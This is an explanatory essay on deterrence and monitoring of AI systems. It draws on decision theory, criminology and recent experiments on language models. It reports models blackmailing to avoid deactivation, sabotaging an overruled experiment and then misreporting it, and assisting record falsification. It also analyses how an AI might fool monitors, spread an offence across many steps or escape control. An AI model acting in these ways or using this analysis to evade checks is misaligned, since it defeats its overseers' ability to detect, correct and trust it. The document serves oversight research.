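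In some games, an intermediate simulation cost is best, because one player would opt out if simulation were free and the other would opt out if it were too expensive. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that there is likely no efficient general method for telling whether simulation will make both players better off.

### Can people bargain with a far more capable AI?

Alice's method works only if the AI she simulates is the one she deals with and it can't tell a simulation from reality. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party could supply fake source code, and that more capable AIs may recognise simulations. Both problems are worst when an AI is far more capable than the people dealing with it.

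If such an AI followed FDT, it would keep a promise only if the other side's decision depended on whether it would keep it. Some people hope it would still keep its promises in general, since an FDT agent pays the driver who rescued it from the desert. Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, thinks they misunderstand the theory. FDT agents have no general preference for cooperation. If someone fills the opaque box regardless of what anyone will choose, an FDT agent takes both boxes.

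Suppose people are deciding whether to release an AI that could then take control of everything, and the AI promises to leave them half. Let k be the probability that they release it if it will keep the promise, and d the probability that they release it if it won't. If controlling everything is worth 1 to the AI, keeping the promise has an expected value of k/2 and breaking it has an expected value of d, so keeping it is better only if k is more than twice d. If the people are equally accurate about both kinds of AI, they must be right more than two-thirds of the time for keeping the promise to be the better strategy. This is Parfit's hitchhiker with a payment of half the value of the rescue.

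Soares doubts that people could meet this condition. He imagines them studying an AI they only partly understand and concluding that it is 50% likely to keep its word. They release it because an average of a quarter of the universe is better than they expect from the next AI. For the same reason, they would also release a treacherous AI that looked the same to them. In that case k equals d, so the AI does better by breaking its promise.

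Predicting better than chance across many AIs would not solve this, just as a demographic predictor's good record doesn't matter to participants who know how it treats their group. If people would make the same decision about a particular design whether or not it was going to betray them, J is 0 for an AI that knows it has that design. Soares adds that an AI has a reason to make its mind readable to the people judging it, but a stronger reason to make it only look readable. He also thinks an AI this capable would probably manipulate its way out before any bargaining began.

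Soares thinks people would not need the bargain even if they could check the promise. Anyone who understood an AI well enough to be sure it would do good things in exchange for release could build one that did them unconditionally. His critics answer that checking a design can be much easier than producing one. They also disagree with him about what the promise would have to spell out. Soares argues that "half the universe for what people value" is not yet a term an AI's plans could contain. The critics reply that a very capable AI would understand what people meant, or could commit to finding out later.

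Other critics accept Soares's argument about half the universe but think he asks for too much. They suggest that an AI might spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on the people alive today. If the promised share is s, keeping the promise is better when k × (1 − s) is greater than d. For a share of one millionth, k has to exceed d by only about one part in a million. Soares replies that an AI could be certain enough to refuse even this. He puts a single star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. To justify keeping that system for itself, the AI would need evidence that its conduct made no difference to the people's decision, and that evidence would have to be about as strong as 80 coin tosses all landing heads. He thinks a superintelligence could get this by working out exactly what those people had failed to examine. The critics warn that an AI willing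 to spare a tiny share might still kill a great many people while taking control.

The AI could also have a reason to keep its word if it is unsure whether it is in a simulation. Suppose developers test it in simulated worlds and release it only if it keeps its promise there. If it cares about what happens in the real world and thinks it is in a test with probability c, giving up a share s of the universe is worthwhile roughly when c exceeds s. The AI would have to think it was more likely than not in a test to give up half the universe, but a one-in-a-trillion chance would be enough for it to give up a trillionth. But Soares expects the AI to recognise when it is in the real world, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run and offers a convincing account of how the AI came to exist.

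His argument is much weaker for an AI that its developers can copy, test and partly understand. If they would release an honest AI 80% of the time and a treacherous one 30% of the time, the AI's expected payoff would be 0.40 from keeping a promise to hand over half and 0.30 from breaking it.

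## What detection rate deters a monitored AI

Developers rarely have the time or money to check everything a deployed AI does. Suppose an overseer checks a random share a of its acts, and the AI can't tell which ones. An unchecked act never produces a flag, so breaking the rule leads to a flag with probability a × h, and complying leads to one with probability a × f. The difference is a × J, and the condition for complying to pay becomes

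a × J > g/L

An overseer who checks 10% of acts with a J of 0.9 therefore deters only acts that gain the AI less than 9% of what it loses when flagged. If a flag takes away 20 points, this deters a lie worth 1.7 points but not one worth 2. To deter the 10-point lie from the earlier examples, the overseer would have to check 56% of answers.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for a model in training, with an extra factor for accidents. A model trying to answer correctly sometimes fails, and one trying to mislead sometimes says something true. If each happens with probability ε, the left side of the condition shrinks to a × (1 − 2ε) × J. With ε at 10%, the overseer who checks 10% of acts deters the model only when its gain is below 7.2% of the loss.

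*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) covers language-model agents that submit reports to an auditor and, if caught lying, lose the gain as well as incurring the penalty. If we ignore false alarms and the effort of writing a report, honesty is at least as good as lying when the chance of detection is at least g/(g + L). For the 10-point lie, this threshold is one third instead of one half.

In *Deterrence* (2017), the criminologist Daniel Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a product of several probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after arrest. Similarly, if an AI's overseers read 80% of flags and act on half of those, a × J falls from 9% to 3.6%.

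### Becker's rational offender

This approach to enforcement goes back to the economist Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, not in their basic motivation. Becker lists lie detection among the technologies that make convictions cheaper.

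For a risk-neutral offender, deterrence depends only on the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment. If the state halves the chance of conviction and doubles the fine, this product stays the same, but the state spends less on police and courts. If all offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be to convict very few of them and punish those extremely harshly.

AI developers face the same temptation, because checks use staff time and computing power, while a larger penalty in training requires almost none of either. The case for rare, heavy penalties is even stronger if the AI is risk-averse. For the model in the earlier examples, with α at 0.1 per point, a 50% chance of losing 20 points is as bad as a certain loss of 14 points. A 10% chance of losing 100 points is as bad as a certain loss of 77, although the average loss is 10 points in both cases.

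### Punishing the innocent

In Becker's model, an offender risks punishment only for crimes he has committed. Later economists added wrongful convictions, which make obeying the law less worthwhile. The result that they harm deterrence as much as wrongful acquittals do comes from Ivan Png's 1986 model. In Rizzolli and Stanca's laboratory games, where the fine equalled the amount a participant could steal, 29% of participants stole when there were no errors. The share was 81% when half of thieves escaped the fine, and 87% when half of honest participants had to pay it.

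Png's result doesn't apply to every false alarm. Rizzolli and Stanca cite an objection by Henrik Lando, who distinguishes convicting someone of a crime that never happened from convicting the wrong person for a real one. Suppose ten AI agents share a codebase, one of them inserts a backdoor, and the overseer blames another. Each agent risks being blamed for another agent's backdoor whether or not it breaks the rules itself, so this risk gives it no reason to break them.

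Other false alarms can do harm that J doesn't measure. Rizzolli and Stanca also cite Kaplow and Shavell's point that judicial errors discourage people from useful activities. For example, an AI that expects to be flagged for legitimate security work may do best by refusing it altogether.

### What an AI has to lose

In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the AI loses only training reward. They say an AI has an incentive to do something when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the AI thinks about reward. The audit condition therefore predicts which behaviour training will reinforce.

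Once training is over, a lower score no longer changes the AI, so being flagged can deter it only if that puts something it wants at risk. It may want to stay deployed, or to keep its present goals, which retraining could alter. Either motive requires the AI to care about what happens after the current task. If it doesn't, a flag that arrives after the task is finished won't deter it.

The loss is also smaller if the AI expects its developers to replace it anyway. Let r be the probability that they will replace it whatever it does. A flag then makes a difference only in the remaining cases, and complying pays when

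a × J > g/((1 − r) × L)

If r is 90%, checking 10% of acts with a J of 0.9 deters the AI only from acts that gain it less than 0.9% of L. If replacement is certain, no detection rate deters it, and it is in the same position as Forethought's misaligned AI with little to lose.

Deterrence weakens gradually as an AI approaches a known retirement date. Suppose the AI values each remaining day of deployment at one point, and a flag ends its deployment immediately. The same checks can deter misbehavior that would gain the AI up to 9 points when it has 100 days left, but only up to 0.09 points when it has one day left.

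Replacement matters less to an AI that mainly wants its successors to share its goals. If good conduct makes its developers more likely to train the next model the same way, the AI still has a reason to behave well on its last day. But if it expects the next model to have different goals however it behaves, the threat of replacement gives it no reason to comply.

These limits restrict how far a developer can follow Becker in using harsher punishment to make up for a lower probability of detection. A developer can double a penalty in training, but the worst it can do to a deployed model is take away everything the model values. Once the penalty reaches that level, the developer can strengthen deterrence only by checking more often, improving the detector, reducing the gain from misbehaviour or giving the AI more to lose.

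### Many small offences and one decisive act

If each act has a 5% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of 50 independent acts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, but a single irreversible act has only a 5% chance of detection.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this arithmetic to annual audits. An auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control inspected. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit (0.8 × 8/20) and 69% over three. The work recommends improving the detection rate, or inspecting the controls most likely to be faulty, rather than adding auditors.

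If the AI loses L at the first flag and then stops, each small offence is worthwhile when its gain exceeds 5% of L, whether the AI offends once or repeatedly. Repetition changes how much the AI can expect to gain in total.

Suppose the AI has to take a prize G in 50 equal parts. On average, it would get 37% of the prize before it finished or was stopped by a flag, and it would have a 92% chance of losing L. The plan is worthwhile only if G is more than 2.5 times L. If the AI could take the whole prize in one act, G would only have to be more than 5% of L. The same monitor can therefore deter a theft 50 times larger when the AI has to carry it out in 50 steps.

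This calculation also assumes that the overseer can still impose the penalty afterwards. If a successful act would put the AI beyond its developers' control, a flag only matters if it arrives in time to stop the act. The AI then gets either the gain or the penalty, so the detection rate must exceed G/(G + L). If the gain is 99 times the loss, the rate must exceed 99%. Random spot checks can't achieve this, so the overseer would have to check every potentially decisive act before it takes effect.

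The 92% figure depends on the misses being independent. Suppose the detector catches 5% of offences because it detects one method in twenty and always misses the other nineteen. An AI that keeps using one of those nineteen can repeat the offence 50 times with no risk of detection.

False alarms add up too. If each honest act has a 1% chance of being flagged, an honest AI has a 39% chance of at least one flag after 50 acts. When a single flag is enough for the penalty, J for the whole series peaks at 0.54 after about 40 acts. By 200 acts it has fallen to 0.13, because nearly all dishonest AIs and most honest ones have been flagged. An overseer who watches an AI for a long time should therefore count its flags rather than check whether it has any.

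### Why some violations persist

So far, the overseer has checked a fixed share of acts. But an overseer who believes that the AI always complies has no reason to keep checking. Suppose the overseer loses 1 point for each check and 10 for each undetected violation. Checks are perfectly accurate and let the overseer repair the damage. The AI gains 10 points from a violation and loses 20 if the overseer catches it. Each cell lists the overseer's payoff first.

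| | AI complies | AI breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks | −1, 0 | −1, −10 |
| Overseer doesn't check | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |

In every cell, one player would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both to randomise, as Alice and Bobble do when they cooperate:

- The overseer checks half the time, which makes the AI's average payoff from a violation 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, the same as for complying.
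- The AI breaks the rule 10% of the time, so skipping a check costs the overseer 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on average, the same as making one.

If the AI never broke the rule, the overseer would stop checking, so some violations must continue. Doubling the penalty to 40 points doesn't change how often the AI breaks the rule, because that depends only on the overseer's payoffs. But the overseer then needs to check only a quarter of the time, so the share of acts that are undetected violations rises from 5% to 7.5%. Halving the overseer's loss from each check cuts the violation rate to 5%.

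Agarwal and colleagues find the same structure in a game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to challenge the answers. Their auditor also loses points when it challenges a good answer. If the auditor in the example above lost 2 points for each needless check, the AI would break the rule 25% of the time, because the auditor would need to expect more violations before checking was worthwhile.

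They also note that two models that learn by gradual updates won't generally settle into this equilibrium, so they adjust the rewards during training. In their experiment, one copy of a small language model wrote Python programs or declined to answer, and a second copy tried to write a test that would expose a bug. After each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards. The share of samples in which the first copy submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, it stayed around 60%.

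On a separate set of coding problems, the solver trained with adaptive rewards submitted wrong programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 84% for one trained with a fixed reward. But the adaptive-reward solver declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run. The results are promising for adaptive rewards, but they are only indirect evidence for the game's predictions, because a wrong program may reflect a lack of ability rather than a response to weak auditing.

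Violations persist in this game because the overseer can't commit to checking. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, show that an inspector can instead announce a strategy first and commit to it. In the example, if the overseer commits to checking 51% of acts, the AI's best choice is always to comply. The overseer then loses an average of 0.51 points, compared with 1 point in the equilibrium without commitment. With commitment, a larger penalty helps the overseer, because at 40 points it needs to check only 26% of acts.

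Announcing random checks deters the AI only if it believes the announcement. According to *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), an overseer who hasn't committed to an inspection policy can credibly threaten random checks only if they expect to do equally well whether or not they check. One way to commit is to have software randomly choose which acts to check, and to make that software hard for staff to switch off when the AI seems reliable.

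### Certainty and severity of punishment

For a risk-neutral agent, doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the punishment. People don't seem to respond this way. Becker cites a widespread belief among judges that the chance of conviction deters offenders more than the sentence does. He shows that if the judges are right, offenders must prefer risk, at least at the punishments they face.

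Nagin's reviews of the research, including one from 2013, support the narrower claim that the certainty of being caught, not the severity of the punishment, deters people. NIJ, the research arm of the US Justice Department, summarized the 2013 review in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". The summary finds no evidence that raising the likelihood of conviction or imprisonment increases deterrence.

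Nagin relies most on five studies of imprisonment:

- In a randomised trial, the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines.
- Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than a similar group with one.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
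- Offending in Florida didn't fall noticeably at age 18, when adult penalties begin.
- In a national survey, young men thought that jail for car theft became more likely when they reached adulthood, by about 5 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

He concludes that lengthening a short prison sentence can deter people, while lengthening a long one does little. The fines trial shows that even certain punishment deters people only if it is unpleasant enough.

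We can't infer from these findings how an AI would weigh certainty against severity. Nagin suggests that people can lose their reputation, relationships and job because of an arrest, whatever the sentence. NIJ adds that offenders often know little about the penalties for particular crimes. An AI has no job or family to lose in the sense that people do, and it could know its developer's penalties exactly. If it calculates expected payoffs, severity could matter more to it than to people, until it has nothing left to lose.

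The AI would also need to know how likely detection is. *Arrested Development*, an article on deterrence research, reports that several studies found no link between people's actual and perceived risk of punishment. If the same is true of a deployed AI, doubling the number of checks without telling it would catch more violations but deter no more of them. In training, by contrast, penalties can change a model's behaviour even if it has no beliefs about the detection rate.

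### The disputed 30% threshold

*Certainty of Arrest and Crime Rates* (Tittle and Rowe, 1974), a well-known study of Florida cities and counties, appeared to find a single threshold. It reported that higher arrest rates went with less crime only where police made an arrest for at least 30% of recorded felonies. The median county had 32.5 felonies per 1,000 people below this level and 11.7 above it.

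Bailey (1976), in *Certainty of Arrest and Crime Rates for Major Felonies*, objected that the earlier study had used one year of data from one state and combined very different crimes. The arrest figures came from the police, and Tittle later concluded that they were probably badly biased. Bailey repeated the analysis with the next year's data and found different thresholds for different crimes. Burglary started to fall once the arrest rate passed 25%, but robbery in cities fell below average only once the arrest rate passed 75%. Murder and rape showed no consistent pattern.

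Later studies also disagreed. *Deterrence and the tipping effect* (1981) found a single threshold in Virginia, at a relatively low arrest rate. Greenberg, Kessler and Logan (1979) followed US cities from 1964 to 1970 and found no meaningful relationship between arrest rates and crime rates. Comparing places at a single point in time can't settle the question, because a high crime rate can overwhelm the police and lower the arrest rate.

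There is little theoretical reason to expect the same threshold everywhere. People have different stake ratios, so they should stop offending at different arrest rates, and crime should fall gradually as the arrest rate rises. A sharp drop at 30% would require most potential offenders to have nearly the same stake ratio.

A sharp threshold is more plausible for copies of one AI model. Copies with the same goals, information and opportunities also have the same stake ratio, so they should all switch at about the same detection rate. That rate could be far from 30%. If a violation gains them 5% of what they would lose by being flagged, they should all comply once a × J passes 0.05. If it gains them half, they should all still break the rule at 0.3.

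## How people and language models respond to a stated accuracy

An agent that followed the break-even formulas would break the rule when detection was weak and comply once it was strong enough. To test whether people or language models do this, an experiment would have to state an accuracy, vary it and check whether their behavior switches. Most experiments so far include only some of these steps.

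### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program had already predicted their choice. The program had been right about 92% of earlier one-boxers and 83% of earlier two-boxers. Its J was 0.92 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.75, which is enough for EDT to recommend one box whenever the small prize is less than three-quarters of the large one. Of the 40 participants, 65% took one box. With so few people, the share in a larger group could easily be between 50% and 80%.

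This doesn't show that most people calculate as EDT does. Uncertainty itself may incline people towards one box, a possibility for which Neal cites the same paper. Someone who knew whether the opaque box was full or empty would probably take both boxes in either case, but someone who doesn't know may not think either case through. Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemma results fit this explanation, since fewer people defected when they didn't know what the other player had done. If the explanation is right, people might take one box even when the predictor isn't accurate enough to justify it.

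*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 participants. In the first two, the clear box held $1 and the opaque box held $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice, and others read that a random device would decide what was in the opaque box. Nobody learned how accurate the AI was. The third experiment used invented scenarios, such as a job interview and a mobile data coupon.

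| Experiment | What participants read | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI prediction | 41% |
| 1 | Random wheel | 26% |
| 2 | AI prediction | 45% |
| 2 | AI prediction, after a short chat with the AI | 42% |
| 2 | Random device | 15% |
| 3 | Prediction by a human expert | 37% |
| 3 | AI prediction | 27% |
| 3 | No prediction | 11% |

The AI didn't actually predict anything, so its J was 0 and taking one box cost a dollar. Naito and Shirado estimate that taking one box reduced overall earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, compared with everyone taking both boxes. The loss is 10.7% if the opaque box is always full, because a dollar is then a quarter of what a two-boxer gets, and 42.9% if the box is always empty, because a dollar is then all a two-boxer gets.

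Participants didn't know that the predictions were fake, so it is fairer to judge their choices by what they believed. With prizes of $1 and $3, the break-even accuracy under EDT is two-thirds. After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants in the second experiment put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy,

- one-boxing is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86
- two-boxing is worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14

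so a participant with the average belief should have taken both boxes even under EDT.

One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, and the difference between them was not statistically significant, with or without the chat. These estimates therefore explain little about who took one box. If the one-boxers had put the accuracy at 75% and the two-boxers at 52%, the overall average could have been the same, but everyone could have been following EDT.

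Naito and Shirado think the groups reasoned differently. One-boxers often explained their choice by referring to the AI's prediction, while two-boxers more often called their choice independent of it. This is roughly the divide between EDT and CDT, but EDT also favors taking two boxes at 62% accuracy, so many one-boxers must have treated their choice as evidence without working out how strong that evidence was. Others may have misunderstood the game or not cared about a dollar, since 15% to 26% took one box even when a random device filled it, which no decision theory recommends.

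One-boxers tended to know more about AI and to be more willing to take risks. The break-even formulas predict the link with risk, because one-boxing gives up a certain dollar for a chance at three. Beliefs about free will made no difference.

In the fourth experiment, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted one-boxing for one group and two-boxing for the other. One-boxing stayed steady in the first group and declined in the second, where the opaque box was empty every time. Still, 31% of the second group took one box in the last round, twice the share who did so with a random device in the second experiment.

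The participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout, so the second group changed its behaviour without a matching change in what people said they believed. The AI's actual accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because more people in the second group began to do what the AI always forecast for them. J was still 0 within each group, since everyone in a group got the same forecast.

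Neither team varied a stated accuracy, so their results can't show at what accuracy people switch. But the results count against Nozick's presumption that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and seem to fit Neal's guess that many people would take only one box better. Naito and Shirado's participants thought the AI was about that accurate, and their prizes gave them much less reason to take one box than Nozick's did, yet more than 40% took only one box.

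### What language models answer

Researchers often test language models on this subject with DTBench, a set of questions that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Of these, 407 have a correct answer, such as what a given theory would recommend, and the other 130 ask what the model itself favors. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 results, models with better decision-theory skills were more likely to favor one-boxing, as were models that did better on general tests of ability.

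The same essay reports informal chats with seven leading models in early 2026, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. All seven took one box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported the same choice from every major model in mid-2025.

The essay's author then asked whether the models would change their answer if the large prize were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000, which raises the break-even accuracy from 50.05% to 99.95%. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. DeepSeek assumed a predictor that was right 99% of the time, correctly calculated the 99.95% threshold and concluded that the predictor fell short. Grok calculated expected values of about $990 for one box and $1,010 for both, but still took one box. Claude also kept to one box, though it wrote that the case for two now felt more tempting. It said switching would show that it had never been a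 principled one-boxer.

Sticking with one box isn't necessarily a mistake, because the question didn't state the predictor's accuracy. Against a perfect predictor, one box pays $1,001 and two pay $1,000. But a model that assumes 99% accuracy, calculates the expected values and then takes one box, the option with the lower value, isn't following EDT. It also isn't hedging between EDT and causal decision theory in the way Nozick later recommended. Even with a perfect predictor, an agent that averaged the two theories would have to put at least 99.9% of the weight on EDT to take one box at these prizes.

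The seven models' answers came from a handful of chats, and their reported confidence changed when the author asked again. In the smoking lesion problem, the models that answered all chose to smoke. FDT recommends both smoking and one-boxing. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) found a similar preference in newer models. It reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which theory is correct.

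Training can change such preferences. The same researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got 0, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. Under EDT, cooperating is better if the copies make the same choice more than 75% of the time. But the training reinforced answers that scored above their group's average, and every answer in a group was scored against the same mix of opponents. Defecting could therefore never score below average, so Kimi learned to defect, even though the copies would all have scored more by cooperating.

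After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from EDT to CDT and 2 changed from CDT to EDT. The researchers think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on exactly this game, but other training with several agents could also shift models toward CDT. A model might then require a more accurate predictor before changing its choice, or stop responding to accuracy at all, even if the stakes stayed the same.

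There is some evidence that models respond to correlation in games, as EDT requires. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Some models cooperated more when they expected the other player's choices to follow their own more closely. This made them seem to treat copies of themselves specially, but they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were equally correlated with theirs. The models differed substantially, however.

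*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling models how similar they are to another player can lead them to cooperate. One measure of similarity it uses is how often two models give the same answer to Newcomb-like questions. A model couldn't directly compare this rate with the 5/7 threshold for the standard prisoner's dilemma, because two models answering at random would agree on about 34% of the questions, and the rate of agreement on the questions may differ from how often the models make the same choice in the game.

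### Stated audit odds

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closer to a direct test of deterrence. It uses a 2025 scenario in which an AI agent faces deactivation and can blackmail the person who decides. The researchers stated the probability of an audit in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work, and tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1 at 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour declined by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models increasingly discussed the figure in their written reasoning.

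Copies of a model in the same situation don't all switch at the same odds. If they shared one break-even point, and it lay within this range, the blackmail rate would drop from 100% to 0% as the odds passed it, but the rate fell by at most 49 points.

One possible reason is that models choose their words partly at random, so their assessment of the stakes may vary between runs. The blackmail rate would then decline gradually even if each run had a sharp threshold, just as crime should decline gradually in a population with different stake ratios. Five settings are also too few to show the shape of the decline in detail. None lies between 10% and 50%, so a sudden drop at 30% would look the same as a steady decline between those two settings.

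The probability of an audit also had a surprisingly large effect. An agent facing deactivation has little left to lose, so even a small chance of success should make blackmail worthwhile. Suppose an audit always stops the blackmail, and the agent would lose a tenth as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding. Blackmail is then worthwhile until the probability of an audit exceeds 1/1.1, or about 91%. If the models were weighing gains against losses, they must have treated the potential loss as larger than the scenario suggests. They may instead have treated a high probability as a sign that the company cared a lot about misconduct.

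The researchers also varied who would suffer the consequences, mentioning layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other AI agents. The models generally acknowledged these harms, but the blackmail rate didn't change consistently. This looks similar to the finding that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. But the harm fell on others, so we can't infer how a model would respond to a larger penalty for itself.

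In another condition, the prompt described the scenario as a behavioural evaluation. A model that took this to mean it was certainly being watched should have behaved at least as well as it did with 95% audit odds. Sonnet 4 did, R1 improved only partly, and Opus 4 hardly changed. Opus 4 may have reasoned that nobody gets hurt in a test, or that a test carries no real penalty. It is hard to tell whether Sonnet 4 treated the audit odds as a threat or as a sign that it was being tested.

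### Hints of human review

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found much weaker effects in a larger study. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated work settings. Each setting gave the model a chance to do something its users wouldn't want. For example, an assistant could hide a message that recommended discontinuing it, or a spam filter could bury a security alert about AI.

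The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently, including whether a person seemed likely to review the model's actions. In one setting, the user asks the AI to email her when it finishes so she can check the messages it sent. The prompt doesn't mention a penalty or give the odds that she will check.

This hint of review seldom had a large effect, and the large effects were not reliably in the expected direction. The models responded much more to goals in their instructions, to conflicts between those goals and people's, and to explicit requests not to act against people's wishes. When goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. Claims about whether anyone could see the model's reasoning had less consistent effects than goals did.

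Whether the misbehaviour would work also made little difference to how the models behaved. In one version of a setting, the AI fails to send a message, but the user is due to meet the recipient later that day anyway. An agent that compares gains with losses has no reason to break a rule when it would gain nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effect as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, but they warn that the cues were often subtle and that they don't know what the models believed about them.

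Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, found a similar pattern in seven open-weight models. In one task, the models filled in records such as tax reports from a fixed set of facts. The researchers tested each model in five scenarios, with and without a notice that someone might check the record. With the notice, false reporting rose in 5 of the 35 comparisons, fell in 7 and stayed the same in 23.

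Telling the models they were being evaluated worked a little better. In a version of the task where models used software tools, it lowered the average rate of false reporting from 32% to 25%, though the result often varied between repeated runs.

Incentives also didn't work as the stake ratio predicts. Adding a sentence that linked the outcome to the interests of the model's role, or of the party it represented, lowered the average rate of false reporting from 37% to 33%, though it should have made lying more attractive. Giving the model a reason to misreport had a much stronger effect. When Qi and colleagues replaced the normal filing rule with an internal one that conflicted with the facts, the rate rose from 1% to 25%.

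### Why a number worked better than a hint

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were in both the audit-odds study and the UK study, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the contrast. The difference in units doesn't fully explain it either. Järviniemi and colleagues measure effects as changes in odds, and a reduction of 18 percentage points more than halves the odds of misbehaviour, whatever the starting rate. A reduction of 49 points divides them by at least eight.

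One likely reason is that a stated probability is hard to overlook. With a remark about checking emails, a model has to notice the remark, infer that someone may catch the misconduct and guess how likely that is. The two studies also made different comparisons. When a prompt puts the odds of an audit at 0%, the model learns that nobody will check, which may encourage blackmail. The UK study compared prompts that hinted at review with prompts that didn't, and a model given no hint could still assume that somebody might look.

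The effect of a stated detection rate also depends on the kind of misconduct. A model almost certainly knows that its company would object to blackmail, but many of the acts in the UK study were milder, and some may not have been deliberate. Recent Claude models sometimes didn't send an email that a user had asked for, in order to discuss the decision first. A model that sees this as reasonable expects to lose nothing if a person reviews it, so L is zero and no detection rate will change its choice.

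In many cases, there was also little misconduct to deter. Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost none, and had to modify their settings to produce enough to study. All 678 unsanctioned acts they recorded for GPT-5 came from a single setting, in which the AI summarises earlier decisions and may fail to flag a wrong one. That setting was one of two in which they didn't vary human review, so their data can't show whether review affects GPT-5. Similarly, in most of the comparisons where the notice about checking records made no difference, there were no false reports with or without it.

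Audit warnings may also work as instructions. They convey that the model's company disapproves of misconduct, and explicit requests to avoid misaligned behaviour had some of the largest effects in the UK study. A prompt that states a 5% chance of an audit conveys the same disapproval as one that states 95%, yet misconduct declined as the stated chance rose. This suggests that the number matters as well, unless models read a higher number as stronger disapproval.

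An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the penalty as well as the audit probability. If a model compares expected gains and losses, a larger penalty should make it switch at a lower audit probability. If it treats the warning as an instruction, it may switch at the same probability whatever the penalty, or not switch at all.

### Do newer models still misbehave?

The models in the audit-odds study date from 2025, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. If a model never blackmails anyone, an experimenter cannot use that scenario to measure deterrence. The model might be following a habit or a principle regardless of the odds of detection, or it might have recognised a well-known test.

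Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new scenarios in which recent models still misbehave. In one, an AI agent on a fictional research project has objected to an experiment, and the project lead has overruled the objection. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Several models often interfered without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 runs. The researchers searched for scenarios that produce failures and developed this one partly by testing it on Gemini, so these figures aren't typical rates.

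In one transcript, Gemini considered whether it would be detected, though it had not been given any odds. It reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment, the team would notice and restart it. It then found that the training program would load a stored file without checking it, so it replaced the file's contents with zeros. The experiment appeared to succeed, and Gemini reported it as a success. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly whether anyone had made changes missing from the report.

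Gemini changed how it interfered in response to the risk of detection, but it still didn't comply. A uniform audit rate, like the one in the blackmail study, can't reveal this kind of response, because every method of breaking the rules is equally likely to be caught. In Gemini's case, the logs recorded the experiment as a success, so a monitor that read only the logs would probably have missed the sabotage.

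Other failures don't involve a gain for the model. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a company founder asks GPT-5.5 to send investors a misleading notice and then to remove a payment to himself from the records. The model did both, and refused only when he asked it to make the board minutes imply that the board had approved the payment. A model that complies because a user asked may not be weighing any gain against the chance of getting caught. Its developers could still use a detector to stop the fraud, but they couldn't use the break-even accuracy to predict when the model would refuse.

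## When the AI can tell whether it is being watched

The condition for random checks, a × J > g/L, assumed that the AI couldn't tell which of its acts the overseer was checking. If it has some idea, it should use w, the probability it gives to being watched in the case at hand. Complying then pays when

w × J > g/L

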